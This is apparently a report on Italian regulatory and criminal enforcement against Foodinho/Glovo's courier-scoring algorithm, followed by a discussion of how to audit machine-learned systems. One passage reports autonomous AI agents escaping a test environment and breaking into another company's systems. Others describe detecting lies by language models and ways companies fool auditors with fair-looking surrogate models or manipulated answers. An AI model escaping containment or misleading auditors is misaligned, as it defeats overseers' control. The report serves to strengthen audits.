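The Garante also told the company to correct its terms and conditions, which had wrongly appointed the couriers themselves as data processors.

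### Tests that the company runs itself

The 2024 testing order required Foodinho to find suitable ways to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct and accurate, and to reduce errors and the use of excessive, outdated or inaccurate data. Foodinho also had to introduce safeguards against improper or discriminatory use of customer feedback. It had 60 days from receiving the decision to begin both tasks and another 90 to finish them. It also had to check again for improper or discriminatory use whenever it changed how feedback counted towards the score.

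The Garante let Foodinho choose the method. It did not require an independent tester, set an acceptable error rate or say which groups of couriers to compare. The company could therefore have recalculated a sample of scores from the same records with the same formula. That test would show whether the software applied the formula correctly, but not whether the records were accurate.

A more useful test would compare a random sample of recorded no-shows with the check-in logs from couriers' phones. If 8 of 400 records were wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, and probably between 1% and 4% after allowing for chance.

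Foodinho had to report to the Garante, with documents, within 90 days of being notified of the decision, or risk another fine. It did not have to show the results to couriers, unions or the public. The checks could run until day 150, so the report was due before they had to be finished. The Garante could ask for the final results later, but the order did not require Foodinho to send them.

The rule on rechecking feedback suits a change like the one Foodinho made between March 2021 and March 2023, when it more than doubled the weight of customer feedback in Florence. The 2021 decision contained the same rule, but Foodinho's 2024 impact assessment does not mention discrimination, which suggests that the company had not done the check.

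The rule also requires a new check only when the algorithm changes. If Glovo opens in a city where customers mark down foreign couriers, the ratings become more biased, but Glovo doesn't have to check again because the formula is the same.

### What had changed by November 2024

The Garante treated the first decision as an aggravating factor when it set the second fine, because Foodinho had made no "significant" change to its handling of riders' data. The score's formula had changed a good deal by 2023, but Foodinho was still profiling riders and ranking them automatically without the safeguards the Garante had ordered.

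The second inspection doesn't show Foodinho defying an order in force, because all six days of it fell after a Milan court had annulled the first decision and before the Court of Cassation reversed that ruling. The 14 months after the Cassation ruling are better evidence of defiance, because most of the practices were still in place when the Garante decided the case.

Foodinho did make or announce some changes during the investigation.

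| Practice | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPS running while the app was closed | Stopped | 22 August 2023 |
| Fixed rating of 4.5 | Deleted | 10 January 2024 |
| "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating" as reasons for closing accounts | Foodinho said it had asked its parent company to switch them off in Italy | March 2023 |
| Couriers' location going to Braze | Foodinho said it had stopped the "technical errors" behind its data sharing | During the investigation |
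| Access to the live map from abroad | Foodinho said that staff of group companies abroad did not have permission | February 2024 |
| Call-centre staff working without instructions | Foodinho said it had supplied instructions | 29 February 2024 |
| Rescaling of scores against the city's fleet | Foodinho said it intended to remove it | February 2024 |

The change in the last row was only planned. Several of the others are known only from the company's own statements, and the Garante still ordered Foodinho to analyse what its SDKs sent and to review access from abroad twice a year. When the Garante assessed the company's degree of fault, it named only one specific measure that Foodinho had put in place to protect couriers, the deletion of the fixed rating. It reduced the fine somewhat because the company was willing to make changes.

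Foodinho said it had not known about the fixed rating or the data going to outside companies. The Garante considered this serious negligence, because a company that uses such complex technology has to check what that technology does.

Deliveroo stopped ranking riders more than eight months before the Garante fined it, so the fine cannot have caused that change. The investigation or the unions' lawsuit in Bologna may have contributed.

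### The size of the fines

Foodinho had about 19,000 active riders at the time of the first investigation, according to All Global News' *Italy Fines Foodinho $3M Over Rider Algorithmic Management*. Its €2.6 million fine came to about €137 per rider. The €5 million fine of 2024 also came to about €137 for each of the 36,545 couriers counted in the second investigation. Deliveroo's fine per rider was much higher, at about €312 for each of its roughly 8,000 riders.

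The match between the two Foodinho figures is probably a coincidence. The Garante considered the number of people affected but did not publish a per-person rate for fines, and the second count includes anyone who delivered even one order in 2022.

The burden of each fine is clearer as a share of turnover. The first fine was 7.29% of Foodinho's annual turnover, which implies a turnover of about €36 million. The Garante considered Foodinho's 2023 turnover when setting the second fine but did not publish the figure. If it was more than €69 million, the second fine was a smaller share of turnover than the first, even though the fine itself was nearly twice as large.

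Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* ranks the €5 million fine fourth among 213 fines in its employment category. But Italian law let Foodinho settle for half if it paid before the deadline to appeal. Centro Diritti Umani's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* reports that the company told the Garante it would pay the reduced amount and not contest the corrective measures. The fine for the repeat violation would then be €2.5 million, or €68 a courier, slightly less than the first fine.

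### The new deadlines and the new notice

Foodinho also asked for more time because the changes were technically complex. The Garante gave it another 90 days, Centro Diritti Umani reports, extending the 30-day deadline for deleting biometric data to 120 days and the 60-day deadlines to 150. If Foodinho received the decision in mid-November 2024, it had to delete the biometric data by about mid-March 2025, begin testing its algorithms by mid-April and finish testing by mid-July.

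Neither the company nor the Garante appears to have published the test results, so the best public evidence of what changed is Glovo's *Privacy Statement for Riders*, last modified in February 2026. The statement is only the company's own description, and earlier Foodinho notices wrongly denied profiling.

Glovo's notice to couriers now describes a "free login" model, in which couriers start a session whenever they like and confirm that they want to receive orders. The notice does not mention slots or the excellence score. This omission alone is weak evidence that the score has gone, because the notice refers couriers to a separate page for full information about algorithms. But Glovo's general manager for Italy also told a Milan court in January 2026 that the company had abolished its "incentive system", which probably means the score and the booking priority that came with it.

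If so, Foodinho went further than the Garante had required. Its reasons are unclear. The Palermo court had ordered it to remove the score's discriminatory effects, and couriers were using the booking system as evidence that they were employees. A company that lets workers log in freely can argue more convincingly that they are self-employed. The Garante's orders may also have contributed, but the timing alone can't show how much.

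Other parts of the notice match the orders more closely. Couriers can ask for human review of order offers and payments, give their view, and contest a decision about offers. Glovo promises that a person will consider a courier's explanation before the company acts on suspected fraud. An icon shows when GPS is active. Glovo says it does not process couriers' location outside a session, unless they switch on a map, in which case the processing happens only on the phone. It says it keeps location data for two years, compared with Foodinho's limit of ten years in 2023.

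The notice fits less well with the order to switch off GPS while the app is in the background. Glovo tells couriers that if they open a navigation app during a session, its own app keeps recording their location in the background. The Garante may have accepted this for active sessions as long as the icon was visible, but if it did not, Glovo is describing a practice it was ordered to stop.

Braze is still listed as a recipient of "Location and Device data". That category covers GPS coordinates, device IDs and battery levels, so the entry does not show whether Braze again receives couriers' positions. Someone could find out by recording the app's traffic, as the researchers did in 2021.

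Glovo's explanation of order offers is also fairly limited. It lists the courier's vehicle and location, the distances, the estimated delivery time, and the order's volume and weight. It leaves out the cash a courier is carrying and any order already assigned from the same shop, both of which staff had described to inspectors as inputs in July 2023.

### Deleted shift records

The abolition of the old system soon complicated a court case in Milan, where four riders had sued Foodinho for employment rights and back pay for 2019 to 2025. The judge asked for records of their shifts and the incentive system. According to LaPresse (2026), the general manager said at a hearing on 13 January 2026 that Glovo had deleted its historical shift data from 19 May 2025 on its privacy officer's instructions. He also said he didn't know how the earlier system had worked or whether it had penalised couriers.

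The riders' lawyers found the explanation implausible because the company had produced such data in a similar case. Foodinho offered to settle for 13.5% of what the riders had asked for.

Foodinho began deleting the shift records about a month after the extended deadline for correcting storage periods. The Garante had objected to how long it kept scores and records of booked slots, so the company may have thought it was complying. But the GDPR does not require a company to erase data that it needs for legal claims, and couriers had been suing Foodinho over their employment status for years. The current notice still allows Glovo to keep delivery and performance data for ten years, which makes it harder to see why Foodinho needed to delete the shift records.

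Without the old shift records, nobody can calculate how much work the four riders lost because of the score. An authority that orders a company to shorten its storage periods could avoid this problem by first having the company give workers copies of their records, or by placing a sealed copy with a court.

### Labour prosecutors take over

On 9 February 2026 Milan's public prosecutors placed Foodinho under urgent judicial control, in which an outside administrator works with management to end illegal practices. They suspected the company of exploiting 2,000 riders in Milan and 40,000 across Italy, some of whom allegedly earned up to 76.95% less than the poverty line (LaPresse, 2026). The evidence included testimony from 39 migrant workers (Eurofound, 2026). L'Unione Sarda's *Deliveroo also faces judicial review over gangmastering* reports that a judge confirmed the measure on 19 February.

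Prosecutors took the same step against Deliveroo Italy about two weeks after the Foodinho order, and a judge also confirmed it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore (2026). Prosecutors alleged that many of Deliveroo's riders worked seven days a week and up to 17 hours a day.

These cases concern pay and working conditions and do not enforce the Garante's orders, but they led to a much more open test of a Glovo algorithm than the one the Garante had ordered. In May 2026, Glovo proposed raising its minimum pay from €10 to €14 an hour, and from €2.50 to €3 a delivery, to get the judicial control lifted. Prosecutors used the June earnings of about 26,000 riders to examine the results of a one-month trial.

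Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026) explains that Glovo's hourly rate depended on how the company counted hours. It used an adjusted measure of delivery time and left out the wait between deliveries. Prosecutors calculated that in one month Glovo recognised about 855,000 hours, or 71.4% of the time between login and logout, and that the average rider lost about 13 hours.

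A rider who receives exactly €14 for each recognised hour would earn about €10 for each hour logged in. The prosecutors calculated that more than half of the riders fell short of €14, while Glovo said practically all reached it.

The 71.4% figure implies almost 1.2 million logged-in hours, of which about 342,000 were unpaid. Paying for those hours at €14 each would have cost Glovo about €4.8 million in June alone, nearly as much as the Garante's full fine. The true cost may be lower, because couriers can be logged in to two platforms at once or turning down orders, and not all of that time is clearly work for Glovo.

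The dispute also shows that free login can replace a shortage of slots with a shortage of orders. If too many couriers log in, they wait longer for each order, and Glovo's plan would not pay them for that time.

Twenty-one months after the Garante ordered Foodinho to correct its notice, prosecutor Paolo Storari called the pay algorithm "completely opaque" and said that workers could not verify it. The current notice states that couriers' pay "may depend on" the number of deliveries, the distance and the hours worked, which is not enough information to calculate it.

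On 28 August Deliveroo announced that it too would raise its minimum pay from €10 to €14 an hour, and would limit working hours. It said these measures, "once verified", would be an important step towards ending the judicial control, according to Reuters' *Deliveroo's Italian arm to pay workers 40% more after labour exploitation probe*. So there is good evidence that the criminal investigations prompted both companies' pay offers, but no comparable evidence links the Garante's fines to the end of Glovo's score.

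The prosecutors also wanted Glovo to hire its riders as employees. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro* (2026) reports that a Milan judge refused to impose this on 21 September, holding that prosecutors should ensure minimum pay but not interfere with the type of contract. The prosecutors appealed, according to Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l’ordinanza del gip* (2026).

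## Which methods would work on machine-learned systems

Foodinho's staff could describe the excellence score in a few sentences because people had written its rule. Many companies instead train a model on past data, and the resulting rule can consist of millions of numbers that no employee chose or could explain to an inspector. Some of the methods that worked on Glovo would work just as well on such a model, but others already had limits when the score was a simple weighted total.

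### What couriers can recover from a weighted total

Suppose couriers in one city pool their records for the same period. For each courier they know the final score and the four raw measures, such as orders delivered and no-shows. Leaving aside the extra weight for recent days, the score is still a weighted sum of the raw measures, because rescaling only shifts and stretches numbers:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

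Each x is a raw measure, each b is the number of points that one more unit of its measure adds to the score, and a is a constant. There are five unknowns, so the records of five couriers are enough to solve for them if those records differ sufficiently.

But b is not the weight. Working through the two rescalings gives

b = 25w/(R × T)

where w is the weight, R is the range of that measure across the city's fleet (its highest value minus its lowest), and T is the range of the weighted totals. For no-shows, b is negative. T is the same for all four measures, so the couriers' data give only w/R for each measure, up to a common scale.

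The Florence weights were 45% for orders and 5% for no-shows. If order counts run from 0 to 200 and no-shows from 0 to 5, then on the common scale each order adds 0.45/200 = 0.00225 and each no-show subtracts 0.05/5 = 0.01, so one no-show cancels out about 4.4 orders. This trade-off is useful for a courier to know, but it would be the same if no-shows had a weight of 10% and the least reliable courier had missed ten slots, so couriers could not tell whether Foodinho had given the right weight.

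To recover the weights, an analyst must multiply each b by R and scale the results to add up to 100%. R depends on the highest and lowest values in the city, and the couriers with those values may not have volunteered. Foodinho could supply the eight minimum and maximum values without naming anyone, or it could tell each courier their four rescaled values, which already take the ranges into account. Five couriers' rescaled values and final scores would then be enough to check the weights.

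The extra weight for recent days makes this harder. If each of the 28 days counts differently for each measure, the analyst has to find 112 multipliers and a constant, which requires data on at least 113 couriers. This is still manageable because the score remains a weighted sum.

### When a model learns the rule

In a learned model, the effect of one input can depend on the others. Suppose a model adds a point for working Saturdays if the courier is full-time and subtracts a point if the courier is part-time. If a sample has equal numbers of full-time and part-time couriers, and both groups are equally likely to work Saturdays, an analyst who fits a weighted sum to the scores will conclude that working Saturdays has no effect on the score.

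The number of possible combinations also grows quickly as inputs are added. A weighted sum of 20 yes-or-no inputs has 21 unknowns, but a model that can treat every combination differently has 2²⁰, or about a million. Workers' data can still show how such a model treats people on average. For instance, the linear models that Binns and colleagues fitted to Uber trips predicted pay well within a single year, although nobody outside Uber knew the rule. But a good average fit is much weaker evidence of how a model treats a courier whose record is unlike the others.

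Companies can also retrain a model often, which changes the rule without anyone choosing new weights. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which covers fairness audits of language models that outside providers run, concludes that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model. It advises organisations to record which version answered each request and to treat any sign of a change as a reason for a new audit. They should also check both decisions and amounts, it says, because bias can move from one to the other. On a delivery platform, a bias that disappears from the pay for each order could reappear in who gets the orders.

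Comparing audits before and after an update takes a lot of data. Suppose an auditor samples 350 couriers from each of two groups and finds that 70% of one and 60% of the other get the slots they want. After retraining, new samples of the same size show a gap of 5 points instead of 10. The standard error of that change is also about 5 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which checks such comparisons against known changes, warns that some procedures give more conclusive answers but also more wrong ones. If the company has kept the old model, running both models on the same couriers would remove much of the noise.

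### Explanations that may not match the model

In its Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain a decision by saying how different data would have changed it. For Glovo's score, such an explanation would reveal a weight that applies to every courier in the city. If the courier in Florence learns that two more points for high-demand slots would have raised the total by 0.34, anyone who knows that the total is a weighted sum can calculate the weight as 0.34/2, or 17%.

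With a complex model, the same statement might not support any firm conclusion about anyone else. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways a model could treat other cases. The paper proves that several popular kinds of explanation are uninformative if the model can be arbitrarily complex. These include explanations giving the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The result holds for any finite number of explanations.

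The same methods become informative when the model is simple enough, for example a decision tree with few levels or a model whose score can change only gradually. A company could therefore make its explanations more useful by guaranteeing a limit on how much the score can change. If one more order never changes a score by more than 0.05, a courier with a score of 3 knows that someone with ten fewer orders and an otherwise identical record scores between 2.5 and 3.5. An auditor with access to the model would have to check that guarantee.

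Couriers could also pool their explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) shows that this can take an enormous number of cases, because each explanation may apply only to people with very similar data. If 20 yes-or-no inputs divide couriers evenly into about a million types, there is only about a 3% chance that even one of the 33,153 pairs among 258 couriers is of the same type. Pay data are more promising, because each driver contributes thousands of trips.

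An auditor who can run the model still has to decide what counts as a correct explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One test keeps only the stated reason and checks whether the model still reaches much the same result, while another deletes it and checks whether the result changes.

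In an invented example, a model gives a courier a 90% fraud score.

| Stated reason | Score with only this reason | Score without this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booking speed | 85% | 80% |
| Location records | 40% | 50% |

Booking speed ranks highest on the first test because it produces almost the full score alone. Location records rank highest on the second because removing them lowers the score most. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on the purpose of the explanation, using notices to people refused credit in the United States as their example. For a courier who wants an account back, the second test seems more useful because it shows which accusation to contest. Both the auditor and the company should choose the test before seeing the results.

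Companies can also design explanations to mislead. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes how a company can build a second model that makes nearly the same predictions as an unfair one but whose explanations look fair. Even when everyone can see the predictions, this can mislead an auditor who relies on the explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

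### What each kind of access can establish

The table applies the five kinds of access to five claims that an auditor might want to check.

| Claim | Public documents | Worker's app | Workers' own records | Supervised use | Database export and query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A field exists | Company's word | Yes, if it reaches the phone | Yes, if the company includes it | Yes, if a screen shows it | Yes |
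| Data leave the phone | Company's word | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A person reviewed the decision | Company's word | No | Partly, from notes and messages | Partly, by showing the procedure | Partly, from detailed logs |
| The score is accurate | Company's word | No | Partly, for errors workers recognise | Partly, one case at a time | Yes, with independent records to compare |
| Groups are treated equally | Company's word | No | Partly, with many volunteers | No | Yes, if the groups are known |

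Glovo's rating was fixed, which shows that a data field can exist without measuring anything. No kind of access lets an auditor fully prove that a person considered a case.

The methods for checking the first three claims work unchanged on learned models, because they don't depend on how the software calculates a score. If staff closed accounts too quickly to have considered them, it makes no difference whether a weighted total or a neural network flagged those accounts. A query filtered to show only human operators would be just as misleading with either system. Traffic recordings also still work, though they cannot show which data the model uses.

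Comparing groups also works on learned models, since it requires only people's results and groups. Accuracy can be easier to define for a learned model, because a fraud prediction is right or wrong, whereas Glovo's score had no true value to compare it with. But once a company closes an account, there is no later activity on it to confirm or disprove the suspicion. Independent investigators could instead examine a random sample of flagged accounts. If they rejected 40 out of 100 flags, probably between 30% and 50% of all the flags were wrong. They would also need to sample accounts the model had not flagged, to estimate how much fraud it missed.

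Recalculating a single score from a learned model requires permission to run the model, which none of the five kinds of access includes. An inspector could check a Glovo score with a calculator, given the fleet's figures and the weighting of recent days. For a learned model, the company would have to keep the version used for the decision and its exact inputs. The auditor could then rerun the model to check whether the score matched the record, and change one input at a time to test the company's explanation.

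Without an order to preserve it, a model may be gone before anyone can test it. Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to select people for benefit fraud checks. After journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet* investigated the model, the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened a case in June 2025. Its first letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse article and asked how the agency selected people for checks on temporary parental benefit. The agency stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* then closed the case. Ending its use may have protected parents from further harm, but it didn't settle whether the model had treated earlier claimants unfairly.

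### How much access is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher write in *Access Denied* (2025) that Casper and colleagues distinguished black-box access from white-box access to the whole model and from grey-box access, which falls in between. Casper and colleagues also described "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation and internal evaluations. Most of the Garante's best evidence was outside-the-box, since it came from records, chats and staff explanations.

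Auditors of the most advanced AI systems often have less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders can often only send queries, and need the developer's permission even for that. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe what happened after autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, as long as Italian inspectors spent at Foodinho. But time on the premises is much less useful if the company controls the questions, and the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

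Still, more access to a model does not always help much. Goyal and colleagues trained thousands of small models whose behaviour they knew, then built auditing programs that had different amounts of data, computing power and access. In one task, the programs estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest programs, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so seeing more outputs helps most directly.

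In another task, the company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different person. A program given only the yes-or-no answers detected these false answers no better than chance. Its AUROC, the chance that it rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, was 0.50. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the model's internal calculations raised it by roughly another 0.11. At the resulting AUROC of about 0.69, the program still makes many mistakes.

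These models had only five inputs, and better auditing programs might do more with the same access. The third task was detecting lies by large language models. With full access and the most data, detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99 for the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 for other kinds, so an auditor should not assume that a tool that catches one kind of deception will catch another.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another. A platform that refuses to show its model could offer more records instead, which would work well for comparing groups but poorly for detecting false answers.

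Zaccour and colleagues make the strongest practical case for limited access. They trained models on data about 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income New Yorkers, then tested how well an auditor could measure racial disparities from incomplete or altered data. Tables that counted each group's correct and incorrect predictions worked well even after they added random noise to protect privacy. With more than 5,000 people, the results stayed reliable when the noise changed each count by 20 on average, but with 1,000 people the limit was about two.

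In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to assess a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination. A delivery platform could likewise publish noisy counts of account closures by age and sex without revealing its model or any courier's record.

Other ways of limiting data were much riskier. When the parole model had a disparity of 7 points, more than 10% of 1,000-person samples and 25% of 500-person samples pointed to bias against the wrong group. Removing an important input before running the model could hide a large disparity. Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) consistently made disparities look smaller, and one generator made groups look equal regardless of the true disparity. Even accurate tables can't show why a disparity exists, so an auditor who finds one will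 usually need individual records next.

### When a company treats auditors differently

Group totals are also reliable only if the company reports its answers honestly, because a company that controls the answers can adjust them until they look fair. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, simulated companies that did this while changing as few answers as possible. The auditor had a private set of examples with known correct answers and suspected manipulation if the company got too many wrong. The simulated companies could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups.

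The researchers let the auditor use up to 5,000 examples, but this eliminated the hidden gap in only one of four cases, where the model judged whether a person in a photo was smiling. Models rarely make mistakes on that task, so false answers stand out. Predicting from census data whether someone has a job is harder, so false answers can pass for ordinary mistakes. Predicting whether a courier will commit fraud is probably more like predicting employment. The researchers also proved that if a company knows how the auditor judges plausibility, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible.

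A second source that the company does not control is more useful. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) proved that an auditor who relies only on the company's audit interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. They then compared the interface's answers with independent observations, guessing people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy. An auditor who checked 127 of 750 answers this way had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation.

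With those figures, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches among the 127 answers, because 5.8% of the guesses are wrong. A company that had falsified a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. The auditor must measure the error rate of the guesses independently, since a company that supplied the rate could exaggerate it to explain away the mismatches.

On a delivery platform, the workers are the natural second source of data. Before an inspection, couriers could save their scores, offers and messages, and inspectors could compare them with the company's records for the same days. The company should not know beforehand which couriers are taking part. A mismatch would not by itself prove deception. The 2023 paper cites differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, and such differences can also come from technical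 faults.

Even if a company answers an auditor honestly, it may later change its model so that the audit's result no longer holds. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much a company could change its model while keeping every answer the auditor had checked. Suppose there are two groups of 500 couriers, and 250 in each group get a good slot, so there is no gap between the groups. To create the largest possible gap, the company would reverse the results of the 250 unsuccessful couriers in one group and the 250 successful ones in the other. If the auditor has checked 100 of these 500 results, the company can still reverse the other 400 and create a gap of 400/500, or 80 percentage points. If the auditor has checked 400, the gap can still reach 20 points.

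This calculation assumes that the company has a completely flexible model and intends to cheat, so real gaps will usually be smaller. A company that uses a weighted total has far less freedom. The scores of five suitable couriers determine the whole formula, so the company could change anyone else's score only by making visible exceptions or using a different rule.

The problem Verma and colleagues describe arises when an auditor approves a model before the company uses it. Auditing past decisions gives firmer evidence, because a later version of the model cannot change who got a slot last month. The company could still falsify its logs, but they would have to match the bookings, payments and messages that thousands of couriers already have on their phones.
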